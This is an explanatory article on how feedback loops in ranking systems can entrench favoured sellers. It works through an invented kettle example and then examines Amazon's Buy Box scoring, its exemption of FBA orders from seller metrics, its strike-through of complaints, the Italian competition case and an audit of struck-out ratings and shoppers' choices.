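# Feedback loops in ranking systems: how a platform's adjustments to performance scores can entrench the sellers it favours

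## What is a feedback loop in a ranking system?

A ranking system is software that uses scores to order competing options or pick one as the default. Online shops use them to choose among sellers, streaming services to choose songs and videos, and public leaderboards to order AI models. The scores draw on performance metrics, numbers that summarise how an option has done so far, such as the share of a seller's ratings that are positive. A feedback loop is a cycle in which an option's score changes its exposure (how often and how prominently users see it), and that exposure changes its later score.

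The main case here is Amazon's marketplace, where several sellers often offer the same product. One of them gets the Buy Box, the box on the product page that holds the default offer, which Amazon now calls the Featured Offer. *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the Buy Box accounts for more than 80% of sales on Amazon. Since Amazon also decides what counts in a seller's score, a small change in its rules can shift a lot of sales between sellers. That effect may then stay the same size or reinforce itself.

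### The four steps of the cycle

Two invented sellers, Ana and Ben, offer the same kettle at the same price. Each satisfies 90 out of every 100 buyers and annoys the other 10 with a late delivery. Every buyer leaves a rating, and 200 people buy the kettle each week.

The cycle begins when the ranking system compares the two scores and makes the higher-scoring seller's offer the default more often. More shoppers then see that offer in the place where buying takes the least effort. This exposure leads to orders, which lead to ratings and complaints. The platform uses these to compute the next score, and the cycle starts again. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the same cycle in recommender systems, which pick songs, videos or products for each user. The system determines what users see, users react, and their reactions become new training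 data.

Users look mostly at the top of a list, so a small difference in score can become a large difference in visibility. De Pasquale and colleagues stress that this happens even when the scores are perfectly accurate. Missing reactions are also hard to interpret. *Beyond Exposure* (2026), a paper on fairness in rankings, points out that a user who did not click on an item may have found it irrelevant or may never have looked at it. A shopper who bought the default kettle without opening the list of other offers has given no opinion of Ben.

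A ranking system has a feedback loop only if its rankings affect sellers' orders and those orders affect their later scores. If the platform scored sellers by a single inspection of their warehouses, orders could not alter the score, so today's ranking could not affect tomorrow's. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) defines feedback as the difference between the score a system produces now and the score it would have produced had it never acted on its earlier scores. The paper's example is a search engine that learns to associate many clicks with news. The engine features results it rates as "newsy", their prominent position brings them more clicks, and those clicks raise their newsiness rating further.

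### Where the platform can intervene

A platform can change which seller wins the default place without any seller getting better or worse. It chooses which metrics to count (ratings, late shipments, refunds, price) and how much weight each carries. It may exempt some sellers from a metric that applies to the rest. It can also set eligibility rules that exclude a seller regardless of its score.

A metric adjustment is a decision about what counts in a performance metric. Suppose Ana and Ben both sell kettles and provide identical service. Each has 100 ratings, of which 90 are positive and 10 are complaints about late delivery. Ana pays the platform to store and deliver her kettles, while Ben ships his own. The platform takes the blame for Ana's late deliveries and removes those complaints from her metric, so her score rises to 100% while Ben's stays at 90%. Amazon has a rule of this kind,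 called the strike-through, which covers some complaints about sellers who use its delivery services. These services include Fulfilment by Amazon (FBA), which stores, packs and delivers independent sellers' goods for a fee.

The exemption means the two sellers' scores can't be compared fairly, because it leaves deliveries out of Ana's score but counts them in Ben's. There is a reasonable case for it, since a complaint about the platform's own van being late is weak evidence of Ana's performance. But Ben did not drive his courier's van either, and the delay is the same for a customer waiting for a kettle.

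### Quality, earlier success and the platform's thumb on the scale

If Ana has sold far more kettles than Ben by the end of the year, she may have offered better service, her early sales may have led to later ones, or the platform's adjustment may have raised her score throughout. An outside observer may not be able to tell which of these happened.

In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) distinguished two reasons why women who had worked in the past were more likely to work in the future. He illustrated them with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball stands for the event in question. In one scheme, each person has an urn with a different mix, draws a ball and puts it back. Someone who has drawn many red balls will probably draw more, because their urn probably held more red balls from the start. In another scheme, everyone starts with the same mix, and each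 red ball drawn adds new red balls to that person's urn. Past success predicts future success in both schemes but causes it only in the second. Heckman calls the second case true state dependence and the first spurious state dependence.

The urns with different mixes represent success that comes from quality, and the urns that change represent success that comes from earlier success. A metric adjustment differs from both, as if the platform lent Ana extra red balls before every draw and took them back afterwards. Her results improve even though she is no better than Ben and her earlier draws did not help her.

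Real markets combine these causes. Mariani, Battiston and colleagues (2024), in *Collective dynamics behind success*, review models in which each product has some intrinsic appeal and popularity attracts more popularity. In these models, small differences in appeal can produce enormous differences in success. A platform's adjustment to a seller's score can also contribute, by giving the seller an early lead that a loop then enlarges.

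### A fixed advantage and a growing one

Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 kettle buyers a week when their scores are equal. Each point of lead moves two buyers a week from the trailing seller to the leading one, and the platform recomputes each seller's share of positive ratings weekly. After the adjustment, Ana leads by ten points, so she gets 120 buyers and Ben gets 80.

If the score consists only of the share of positive ratings, Ana's lead does not grow. Each week she satisfies 108 of her 120 buyers, the platform removes the 12 delivery complaints, and she scores 100% again. Ben satisfies 72 of his 80 buyers and scores 90% again. Ana collects more ratings than before, but in the same proportions, so her lead is still ten points in the fiftieth week. This is a fixed advantage, a bonus that raises an option's score by the same amount each period. Ana still sells 40 more kettles than Ben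 every week, and the accumulated difference may be enough to ruin him, but the weekly gap does not widen.

Now let the platform add one point to the score for every 20 ratings a seller has ever received. Ana's 40 extra ratings from the first week are worth two points. Her lead rises to 12, she gets 124 buyers, and those buyers leave still more ratings. A milder version of the rule counts only the previous week's ratings. Ana's buyers, out of 200 a week, develop as follows:

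| Week | Share of positive ratings only | With a bonus for last week's ratings | With a bonus for all ratings to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 124 | 124 |
| 3 | 120 | 125 | 129 |
| 4 | 120 | 125 | 135 |
| 10 | 120 | 125 | 200 |

Both bonuses create a loop, but the bonus for last week's ratings creates a weak one, which adds five buyers to the fixed advantage and then stops. The important quantity is the loop strength, which is how much a one-unit change in this week's score changes next week's score.

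If only the share of positive ratings counts, Ana and Ben are level again as soon as the platform withdraws the exemption. With the lifetime bonus, an exemption that ends after three weeks leaves Ana with about 146 more ratings than Ben, which add seven points to her score. She gets about 115 buyers in the fourth week and more each week after that, even though the same rules now apply to both sellers.

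*Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) makes a similar distinction for websites. In its model, a site that starts with a higher rank can keep a constant advantage in visits over a rival, but if users favour highly ranked sites strongly enough, the ratio between the two sites' chances of a visit increases as more people search, so rank alone can reinforce a lead. In *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019) give the example of search results at the top of the screen, which attract clicks that make them appear more relevant to other users. A lead that began by luck can last in such systems.

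Dash and colleagues suggest that Amazon's strike-through may start a loop in which the Buy Box algorithm selects a seller who uses Amazon's services, Amazon strikes out some of the complaints that follow, the seller's metrics rise, and the algorithm becomes more likely to select that seller again. The kettle example shows a gap in this chain, because removing the same proportion of complaints gives the same boost however many orders a seller handles. For the advantage to grow, something in the score or in the behaviour of sellers and buyers has to respond to volume. One candidate is the number of ratings, which Amazon displays beside the offers and which Dash and colleagues criticise for reflecting a seller's scale rather than the quality of service. Ana might also spend the extra income from the adjustment on lower prices or better packing, and so honestly earn a higher score.

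### Reinforcing and self-correcting feedback

Engineers call a feedback loop positive if it reinforces a change, pushing it further in the same direction, and negative if it corrects the change by pushing the other way. Positive and negative here don't mean good and bad. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a thermostat, a negative loop that turns the furnace on when a room cools and off once the temperature has recovered.

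Ana's success could correct itself in this way. If she can't pack 124 orders a week with care, buyers will receive broken kettles and complain, and the complaints will lower her score until some orders go back to Ben.

Reinforcing feedback also does not have to grow without limit. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, think it more useful to ask where a system settles than whether its feedback is positive or negative. Saturation can halt a reinforcing loop, as happens when Ana runs out of buyers to win. A loop may even remove an error. In one of their simulations, a recommender system initially underestimates how much one group of users likes an item. Its recommendations provide accurate new data on these users' interests, and after 50,000 rounds the underestimate has almost disappeared.

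Buyers' judgement can also reduce an undeserved lead. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) argues that gaps between popularity and quality usually close, even though people are drawn to what is already popular. In van de Rijt's experiment, which ran long enough for each trial to settle, the better option ended up more popular every time. According to *The marginal majority effect* (2024), a choice between two items can lock in when the pull of a slight majority is stronger than the effect of the difference in quality, and it corrects itself when the pull is weaker.

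That does little to help Ben. He and Ana are equally good, so buyers have no difference in quality to discover, and nothing offsets even a slight preference for the leader.

### What is at stake

A fixed advantage puts Ben behind by a known amount, and he can win back his 20 buyers with a lower price if his margin allows it. If a feedback loop makes the advantage grow, the same discount recovers less of the lost ground each week he waits. Newcomers are in an even worse position because they start with no record.

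A feedback loop does buyers little harm unless the favoured seller is worse than the rival. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) describes how a system that uses popularity as a substitute for quality it cannot observe may settle into promoting worse items over better ones. An adjusted metric can also mislead buyers without a feedback loop. Someone comparing Ana's 100% with Ben's 90% will wrongly expect fewer late kettles from Ana.

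Feedback loops matter to the platform too, because scores that partly reflect its past choices are a less reliable guide to which sellers are good. The platform may also be accused of self-preferencing, which means treating its own products, or the users of its own services, better than comparable rivals. Amazon collects fees from sellers who use its fulfilment and delivery services, which Dash and colleagues count as a financial incentive to favour those sellers. Amazon has consistently denied any systematic preference and says its selections reflect what customers want.

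### Why a lopsided market does not prove a loop

If the platform always gave the default place to the top scorer and every shopper bought the default, a one-point lead would give Ana all 200 buyers in the first week. The result would be extremely unequal even though no feedback had taken place.

Sociologists who study success have met the same difficulty. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) write in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* that reinforcing feedback would produce extreme inequality, but that such inequality can also arise when modest differences in some hidden trait lead to disproportionate differences in success. Following the same sellers over time does not settle the question by itself. A good seller does well this year and next year for the same lasting reasons, so the two years' results are correlated whether or not one affects the other. Wager and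 colleagues similarly point out that today's and tomorrow's automated predictions are almost always strongly correlated, with or without feedback. To detect a loop, someone has to change a score for a reason unconnected with the seller's merits and see whether later scores respond.

This limits what anyone can infer from Amazon's sales figures. Dash and colleagues found that, over two weeks in four countries, Amazon won between 80% and 88% of the Buy Box contests it entered. In India, the figure covers two merchants in which Amazon held stakes. Better service, a fixed advantage or a feedback loop could each produce that share.

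## How did Amazon score sellers who used its warehouses?

To judge between those explanations, we need to know what went into Amazon's scores. The most detailed public account is the decision in case A528, published in AGCM's *Bollettino Settimanale* (2021), the weekly bulletin of Italy's competition authority. The authority fined Amazon over advantages it gave to FBA sellers in its Italian store. It relied on the company's written answers and on documents from an inspection of Amazon's Milan offices, and it withheld many details as confidential. The decision mostly describes the rules of 2019 and 2020, and Amazon has since changed several of them.

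### Three limits and one exemption

Amazon judged independent sellers on three metrics, each a share of the seller's orders over a set period.

| Metric | Orders that counted against the seller | Period | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective orders | Those with a one- or two-star rating, a claim under Amazon's refund guarantee, or a card payment reversed after a complaint | 60 days | Below 1% |
| Cancellations | Those the seller cancelled before dispatch | 7 days | Below 2.5% |
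| Late shipments | Those the seller confirmed as dispatched after the due date | 10 or 30 days | Below 4% |

Amazon warned sellers who broke a limit. If the problem continued, Amazon suspended them from selling until they had drawn up and carried out a plan to fix it. For late deliveries, Amazon accepted a change of logistics company as one remedy.

The 1% limit is strict for a small business, because a seller with 100 orders or fewer in 60 days breaks it with a single defect.

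Amazon did not count FBA orders in any of the three metrics. A seller who sent everything through FBA had no score, and a seller who used FBA for part of the stock was scored only on the rest. Ana and Ben, the kettle sellers, each have one order in ten arrive late. If those buyers leave one- or two-star ratings, Ben's defect rate is ten times the limit and he risks losing his account. Amazon does not calculate a defect rate for Ana, because she uses FBA.

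### How the Buy Box algorithm added up a score

Amazon told the AGCM that the Buy Box was meant to show the offer customers would most likely choose if they compared every offer in detail. Its algorithm worked in two stages, starting with seven filters that removed unsuitable offers. The public version of the decision names only one filter, which applied when a seller listed the same product twice, once through FBA and once with the seller's own shipping. If the FBA price was too far above the other price, neither offer could appear in the Buy Box. Amazon said it dropped this filter in March 2020 because the others made it redundant.

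The algorithm then scored the remaining offers on five features:

score = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₃ + β₄X₄ + β₅X₅

Each X is the value of a feature and each β is the weight on it. The offer with the highest score took the Buy Box. Three of the features are confidential. The other two are the ones that depended on FBA:

- X₂ rated the seller's performance over the previous 12 months from 0 to 1, using information such as bad reviews and late deliveries. Because the seller metrics did not cover FBA orders, the algorithm set X₂ to its maximum of 1 for every FBA offer.
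- X₅ was 1 if the offer qualified for Prime, Amazon's paid membership with fast, free delivery, and 0 if it did not. FBA offers qualified. Until August 2019, independent sellers in Italy had no other way to get the Prime badge. Amazon then launched Seller Fulfilled Prime for sellers who ship their own goods and meet its delivery conditions.

The example below uses invented weights of 20 for performance and 15 for Prime. Ben's performance value of 0.9 is also invented, and so are the 50 points that each offer gets from the three confidential features.

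| | Ana, using FBA | Ben, shipping his own | Ben, in Seller Fulfilled Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other features | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Performance (weight 20) | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 × 0.9 = 18 | 20 × 0.9 = 18 |
| Prime (weight 15) | 15 × 1 = 15 | 15 × 0 = 0 | 15 × 1 = 15 |
| Score | 85 | 68 | 83 |

With these numbers, most of Ana's lead comes from Prime. If Ben joins Seller Fulfilled Prime, he still trails by two points and loses the box, which goes to the seller with the highest score. Suppose a 1% price cut adds one point. Ben would then have to undercut Ana by more than 17% without Prime, or by more than 2% with it.

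The exemption helps sellers most when they would otherwise score worst. Ana gains two points from the automatic 1 if her own record would have earned her 0.9, and eight if it would have earned her 0.6.

Amazon keeps the real weights secret. The AGCM calculated that a Prime offer was two to three times as likely as a non-Prime offer to win the Buy Box. It did this by comparing the number of featured offers that were Prime with the number that were not. That ratio also rises when more sellers join Prime, so it is only a rough guide to how much weight Prime carried. The authority also found that 60% to 70% of independent sellers' sales in Italy in 2019 went through the Buy Box, less than the estimate for Amazon as a whole.

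### Could the advantage grow?

Under the Italian rules, an FBA offer's performance value was fixed at 1, the top mark, so striking out another complaint could not improve its score. The advantage therefore did not grow with Ana's sales, which weakens the strike-through loop that Dash and colleagues suggest.

A loop could still have arisen through the weights. Amazon estimated them with statistical and machine-learning methods from data on what customers viewed and bought. It estimated them separately for each product type and for Prime members and other customers, and used the same weights for every seller. This supports Amazon's claim that the algorithm followed customers' preferences. But customers' purchases also depend on which offer is in the Buy Box. If Prime offers already hold the box more often, some people will buy them because they are the default. Unless Amazon corrected for position,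 it would count those purchases as evidence that customers value Prime. The weight on Prime would then rise, which would put more Prime offers in the box. Such a loop would favour Prime offers as a group, but would not help Ana against another FBA seller.

### Crossing out complaints

The strike-through is a separate rule from the exemption. It affects the ratings buyers see on a seller's profile, including the percentage of positive feedback.

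Amazon introduced this policy for FBA orders on 27 January 2009, according to ChannelX (2009), a trade news site for online sellers. Sellers could ask Amazon to review a bad rating that concerned delivery or customer service, both of which Amazon handles for FBA orders. Under Amazon's rules, as quoted by Dash and colleagues, the policy now covers comments that are entirely about the delivery of an FBA order. It also covers comments that are entirely about a late or missing parcel, if the seller sent it on time with postage from Buy Shipping, Amazon's service for buying delivery labels. Sellers who ship with postage from anywhere else cannot use the policy.

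Amazon puts a line through the complaint, but buyers can still read it. eComEngine (2017), a guide from a company that sells software to Amazon sellers, explains that the star rating stops counting towards the seller's score. Below a complaint about an FBA order, Amazon adds, "This item was fulfilled by Amazon, and we take responsibility for this fulfillment experience." On orders that sellers ship themselves, the message can read "The fulfillment issues associated with this order were not due to the seller", according to a post by Seller_1mBG7qHG97CrX on Amazon's seller forum (*Seller is getting strike-through FBM feedback removal. How?*).

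In one profile that Dash and colleagues reproduce, two of five reviews are positive and Amazon has struck out two of the other three, which raises the seller's positive share from 40% to 67%. Their measurements across thousands of sellers show how typical such a gap is. One struck-out complaint was about packaging and a refund, and the other was about receiving a used product. It is hard to tell who was responsible for the second problem, because a warehouse may have sent out a returned item by mistake or the seller may have supplied used stock.

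Another case fits the written rule less well. In *Amazon fulliment v Merchant Fulliment*, a thread on the same forum, a seller quotes a buyer whose product stopped working after about two minutes. Amazon had treated this as a fulfilment problem and taken responsibility for it. A single forum post can't show how often that happens, but if Amazon applies the rule loosely, the strike-through also hides faults in the goods.

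Amazon has used the policy to promote FBA. The AGCM found that in a 2013 training video on maintaining good sales performance, Amazon suggested that sellers consider FBA and mentioned the deletion of negative feedback about delivery and customer service.

### Who is responsible for a late parcel?

Amazon said it left FBA orders out of the metrics because sellers should answer only for what they control. It also told the AGCM that it could monitor FBA orders itself and step in when something went wrong, but had no first-hand information about orders that sellers shipped themselves. It said its own network delivered at least 95% of orders on time and drew fewer complaints than sellers' own deliveries.

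Leaving FBA orders out of the metrics entirely went further than this reason justifies, because it excluded sellers' own faults as well as Amazon's delays. For example, refund claims count as defects, and buyers can make them when goods are not as described. The seller is responsible for an accurate description, whoever delivers the parcel.

Merchant-fulfilled sellers object that they have no more control over a courier than Ana has over Amazon. In *is there a way to strike through seller feedback*, Seller_nNy3Obem3SKzh had paid Royal Mail for 24-hour tracked delivery, but two parcels arrived two days late and both buyers left negative feedback. In another thread, *Is it possible to remove negative seller feedback due to courier delays?*, a fellow seller gives the usual answer that sellers who buy their own postage have chosen the courier, so Amazon holds them responsible for the courier's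 delays. Amazon applied the same logic in Italy when it accepted a change of logistics company as a remedy for lateness. But that logic would also apply to Ana, who chose Amazon as her logistics company and could leave.

Amazon's better information about FBA orders is a good reason to measure them differently, but a weaker reason to give every one full marks. If warehouse records showed that 97% of a seller's FBA orders arrived on time, Amazon could have used that figure in the score. Giving every order full marks would cause only a small error if nearly all FBA orders went well, but a larger one for sellers whose goods or descriptions were poor.

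Amazon used performance data both to decide whether to suspend sellers and to predict which products would satisfy customers. Its argument about control applies only to the first use. Whether Ben or his courier caused a delay matters when Amazon is deciding whether to suspend him, but not when it is predicting which kettle will satisfy the next customer.

The AGCM concluded that nothing about how FBA worked justified limiting the exemption and the other benefits to its users. Amazon replied that FBA was optional and required no minimum stock.

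### What Amazon has changed

By August 2020 Amazon had replaced the performance feature in the Buy Box formula. It told the AGCM that performance had become less important as the company refined the weights to reflect customers' preferences. The new feature used a few indicators, including chargebacks (reversed card payments) and the number of orders in the past year that had not been cancelled. Amazon said it calculated these indicators the same way for every offer, whoever sold or shipped it.

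That removed the automatic full mark for FBA offers, but it may have introduced a different problem. The authority describes the chargeback indicator as a percentage and the other indicator as a number of orders. If Amazon used a count, sellers with more orders scored higher, and the Buy Box brought them more orders. In the kettle example, a bonus for volume made Ana's lead grow. However, the authority may have described a percentage loosely, in which case this loop does not arise.

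Amazon has also stopped using Prime eligibility as a criterion for the Featured Offer in some countries. *EC Commitments*, its notice to sellers, said the change would apply from June 2023 in seven EU stores, not including Italy's. Amazon made a similar promise to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which runs until June 2028. Fast and free delivery still count in the EU stores, so FBA sellers may keep part of their advantage for reasons that matter to customers.

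The largest recent change is the removal of an eligibility check. The CMA explains that Amazon checked whether each seller qualified for the Buy Box before its algorithm compared any offers. Amazon announced in *Updates to Featured Offer eligibility requirements* that it would remove this check from July 2026 because it no longer helped customers. It said it would still choose the Featured Offer on criteria such as price, delivery speed and performance.

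A pass-or-fail check can create its own feedback loop. Suppose the check uses the 60-day defect rate and Ben sells five kettles a day, or 300 in 60 days. Three complaints in one bad week put his defect rate at 1%, and he fails. He loses the Buy Box, and his sales fall to one kettle a day. A month later, his 60-day total is only 180 orders, so his defect rate has risen to 1.7% with no new complaints. The loop ends when the bad week drops out of the 60-day period, but by then he has lost weeks of sales. Without the check, the same complaints can still lower his position, but they no longer exclude him automatically.

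Amazon has published neither the weights nor a full timetable by country, so it is unclear how much each metric now matters. An analyst quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, thinks that complaints and chargebacks have moved from the eligibility check into the ranking formula. Before the change, Amazon said on a US help page, *Become the Featured Offer*, that order defects, cancellations and late shipments could weigh more heavily than other service metrics. These are the three metrics from the Italian case, and they don't match the revised feature that Amazon described to the AGCM. The formula may differ between countries or may have changed again.

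The rollout reached the EU and the UK on 20 July 2026, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Is Removing Seller Eligibility Requirements for the Featured Offer* (2026). Amazon plans to finish worldwide by the end of the year, but as of early December it does not appear to have announced completion.

Merchant-fulfilled sellers must still meet performance limits to keep selling. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks the failing FBM offer, not the account, from August 31* that since 31 August 2026 Amazon has blocked only the individual offer that breaks a limit, leaving the rest of the account alone. The limits cover order defects (still capped at 1%), cancellations, late shipments and on-time delivery. One seller complained that a single defect could now get a slow-selling product removed, and saw this as pressure to join FBA. Another objected that Amazon was blaming the product for the carrier's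 mistakes.

The strike-through policy also appears to remain in place. eComEngine still described both qualifying cases when it updated its guide in January 2026. eDesk's *Amazon Feedback Removal*, an undated guide from another software company, lists complaints about Amazon's handling of FBA orders as one of the four kinds of feedback Amazon will remove.

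## How much did struck-out complaints change sellers' scores and buyers' choices?

Amazon's written policy doesn't show how often it strikes out complaints or whether buyers would choose differently if it stopped. Dash and colleagues studied both questions in Amazon's Indian, US, German and French stores. They could not inspect Amazon's software, so they used pages that shoppers can see. They recorded more than 75,000 Buy Box contests, collected over 4 million ratings of 4,000 sellers, and asked shoppers which offers they would choose.

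### How often Amazon struck out low ratings

In each country, the researchers collected up to a year of ratings for 1,000 sellers who were receiving a lot of feedback. Amazon counts four or five stars as positive, so the researchers classed three stars or fewer as low. Striking out any low rating, including a neutral three stars, raises the seller's share of positive ratings.

| | India | US | Germany | France |
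|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of FBA sellers' ratings that were low | 28% | 13% | 7% | 8% |
| Low ratings struck out: FBA sellers | 74% | 82% | 56% | 64% |
| Low ratings struck out: sellers using only Amazon's delivery | 22% | 15% | 6% | 4% |
| Low ratings struck out: merchant-fulfilled sellers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fall in FBA sellers' median positive share with struck-out ratings restored | 20 points | 11 points | 5 points | 7 points |

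Amazon struck out a larger share of low ratings in the US than in India, but Indian FBA sellers gained more because they had more low ratings to begin with. Strike-throughs removed 21% of all their ratings, compared with 11% in the US, 5% in France and 4% in Germany. Some large sellers gained more than the median, including Appario Retail, one of the two Indian merchants in which Amazon held a stake. It displayed 87% positive feedback, but would have had 61% if the struck-out ratings were counted.

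The zeros for merchant-fulfilled sellers partly reflect how the researchers sorted the sellers. A companion article, *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), explains that they looked for sellers with no struck-out ratings and then checked by hand how those sellers shipped their goods. This method would have missed a merchant-fulfilled seller with even one struck-out rating. But Amazon's policy does not cover merchant-fulfilled sellers, so the true figure was probably close to zero anyway.

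### Which group of sellers had better ratings?

Adding up the ratings in each group shows how much the policy matters. Indian FBA sellers received 462,443 ratings, of which 131,664 were low, leaving 330,779 positive ones. Amazon struck out 97,603 of the low ratings. The share of positive ratings is therefore:

- with all ratings: 330,779 ÷ 462,443 = 71.5%
- as displayed: 330,779 ÷ (462,443 − 97,603) = 90.7%

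Merchant-fulfilled sellers had no ratings struck through, and 16,349 of their 19,327 ratings (84.6%) were positive. For FBA sellers, 71.5% of all ratings were positive, 13 percentage points lower. The strike-through policy raised the FBA sellers' displayed figure by 19 percentage points, or 27%, which put them 6 points ahead of merchant-fulfilled sellers.

The same calculation for the other countries gives a more mixed picture:

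| | FBA, all ratings | FBA, as displayed | Merchant-fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 71.5% | 90.7% | 84.6% |
| US | 86.9% | 97.4% | 89.6% |
| Germany | 92.7% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| France | 91.6% | 96.8% | 90.5% |

Restoring every struck-out complaint puts FBA sellers behind other sellers in India and the US. In Germany and France, FBA sellers stay slightly ahead even then, and the strike-throughs widen their lead.

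Dash and colleagues compared medians instead of totals and found a reversal in Germany as well. A seller with 50,000 ratings strongly affects a total but counts only once in a median. Totals are therefore closer to the experience of the average buyer who left a rating, while medians better reflect that of the typical seller. The medians for merchant-fulfilled sellers come from only 47 sellers in India and 90 in Germany. Since the researchers chose sellers with a lot of feedback, the data also provide little information about small shops like Ben's.

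Restoring every complaint is one way to treat the two groups alike. It holds FBA sellers responsible for Amazon's late deliveries, just as Amazon holds merchant-fulfilled sellers responsible for their couriers. Amazon could instead strike out delivery complaints for everyone. In India, merchant-fulfilled sellers would match the 90.7% displayed for FBA sellers if Amazon removed about 43% of merchant-fulfilled sellers' low ratings, compared with the 74% it removed for FBA sellers. It is unknown how many of merchant-fulfilled sellers' low ratings concerned delivery, so it is unclear which group would lead under that rule.

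### Did shoppers agree with the Buy Box?

The researchers collected the Buy Box data by running 100 popular searches in each store and visiting the products on the first page of results. They counted each visit to a page with at least two sellers as a contest, so the same product could appear many times over the two weeks.

Amazon, or one of its affiliated merchants in India, won most of the Buy Box contests it entered. Another seller was cheaper, including delivery charges, in 29% of those wins in India, 26% in the US, 14% in Germany and 12% in France. In one Indian example, the affiliated merchant Cloudtail India held the Buy Box 90% of the time at 301 rupees. Its rival D-cart asked 250 rupees and never won, although the two sellers displayed similar shares of positive feedback, at 89% and 86%.

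Faster delivery might justify a higher price, but the researchers did not include exact delivery times in their analysis. They also browsed from a Prime account. In Italy, Amazon estimated the weights in its formula separately for Prime members, so shoppers without Prime may have seen different winners.

To compare the algorithm's choices with shoppers' own, Dash and colleagues surveyed 50 people in each country. Each person ranked four offers for each of 15 products as if they were about to buy. The offers showed the price, the seller's name and ratings, and whether Amazon fulfilled the order.

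| | First choices for Amazon or its affiliates | Buy Box wins for the same products |
|---|---|---|
| India | 54% | 90% |
| US | 21% | 92% |
| Germany | 20% | 74% |
| France | 29% | 83% |

These gaps are large, but they exaggerate the disagreement because the Buy Box can hold only one offer at a time. If 54 out of 100 shoppers prefer the same seller, always showing that seller suits the most shoppers, even though 46 would rather have someone else. This could partly explain the Indian gap. The US and German results are harder to explain this way, because Amazon got less than the 25% expected if people had picked among the four offers at random.

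The choice of products also works against Amazon. The researchers selected only products for which Amazon or an affiliate had won the Buy Box without offering the lowest price. This is a sensible way to look for favouritism, but it excludes every case where Amazon was cheapest and shoppers might have agreed with the algorithm. The results therefore don't measure how often shoppers disagree with the Buy Box in general.

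### Restoring complaints and hiding the number of ratings

Dash and colleagues then changed the metrics shoppers saw, but only for India, because Amazon does not publish seller ratings for itself in the other three countries. Four groups of 50 people judged the same 15 products. One group saw the metrics as Amazon displayed them, and another saw corrected metrics that included the struck-out ratings. The other two groups saw the displayed and corrected metrics respectively, but without the number of ratings each seller had received.

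The table shows the share of first choices that went to each type of seller. The figures for other FBA sellers and for sellers outside FBA are differences between published totals.

| | Displayed metrics | Corrected metrics | Displayed metrics, number hidden | Corrected metrics, number hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's affiliated sellers | 54.3% | 28.5% | 14.5% | 6.9% |
| Other FBA sellers | 26.9% | 36.0% | 57.6% | 47.7% |
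| Sellers not using FBA | 18.8% | 35.5% | 27.9% | 45.4% |

Correcting the metrics cut the affiliated sellers' share by 26 percentage points, or 47%. Hiding the number of ratings cut it by 40 points, or 73%. Correcting the metrics when the number was already hidden cut the share by only another 8 points, but this was about half of what remained. The correction therefore had a similar proportional effect whether or not the number was hidden.

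When the number of ratings disappeared, most of the affiliated sellers' lost votes went to other FBA sellers, who gained 31 points, while sellers outside FBA gained 9. Sellers outside FBA gained more from correcting the metrics, which added 17 points and nearly doubled their share. For someone in Ben's position, the struck-out complaints may matter more than the number of ratings.

Each group's 750 answers came from only 50 people, and one person's answers are likely to be similar. If we cautiously count each person as a single answer, the margin of error is about 19 points for the 26-point fall and 17 points for the 40-point fall, so both effects are probably real. The 17-point gain for sellers outside FBA is borderline, and the 8-point fall could be chance. The group that saw Amazon's displayed metrics was also the Indian group from the earlier survey, so differences in who took part may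 explain some of the gaps.

### Why the number of ratings matters

The affiliated merchants sold across every category and had on the order of a million ratings each, while most of their rivals had hundreds or thousands. This difference was much larger than the difference in the share of positive ratings, where a shopper might see 89% against 86%. In the four-country survey, 60% of the Indian responses mentioned the number of ratings as a reason for a choice.

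Dash and colleagues acknowledge that shoppers may reasonably prefer a seller with a long record. If Ana has 90% positive feedback from 5,000 buyers and Ben has 90% from ten, her figure is much more reliable. But a large number of ratings does not make a poor score better. If both had 40%, the 5,000 ratings would make it nearly certain that Ana was a bad seller, while Ben might have been unlucky.

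In experiments reported in *The Love of Large Numbers* (2017), participants sometimes preferred a product with more reviews even when a statistical model indicated the alternative was probably better. They made this mistake when choosing between two low-scoring products, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Favor Highly-Reviewed Products, Even When They Shouldn't*. Stanford News (2017) reports that the researchers also found no relationship between the number of reviews and the rating across more than 350,000 Amazon products. These studies concern product reviews rather than seller ratings, but they suggest that shoppers treat popularity as a merit in itself.

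The number of ratings could also drive a feedback loop because it grows with sales, as in the kettle example. Striking out complaints raises a seller's share of positive ratings but, on its own, gives only a fixed advantage.

The survey does not show how strong such a loop would be. Hiding a million ratings is a drastic change, whereas a week's sales might take a seller from 1,000 ratings to 1,040. Researchers would need to know how shoppers respond to that small increase. The result may also be specific to India, because few participants elsewhere mentioned the number of ratings, though Amazon's own offers there showed none.

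### What shoppers thought of the strike-throughs

Dash and colleagues asked another 100 people about the policy. Most shopped on Amazon regularly, but 78 had not known that Amazon struck out feedback. A buyer who compares only the percentages is unlikely to see the struck-out complaints on a seller's profile.

The participants then read Amazon's rule and judged 30 real complaints that Amazon had struck out. In 39% of the 3,000 judgements, they thought that the rule did not justify the decision. Their answers depended heavily on the subject of the complaint:

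| Complaint about | Judgements that Amazon was right to strike it out |
|---|---|
| Order not delivered | 80% |
| Returns | 72% |
| Other delivery problems | 68% |
| Damaged product | 42% |
| Wrong product | 34% |
| Product quality | 33% |

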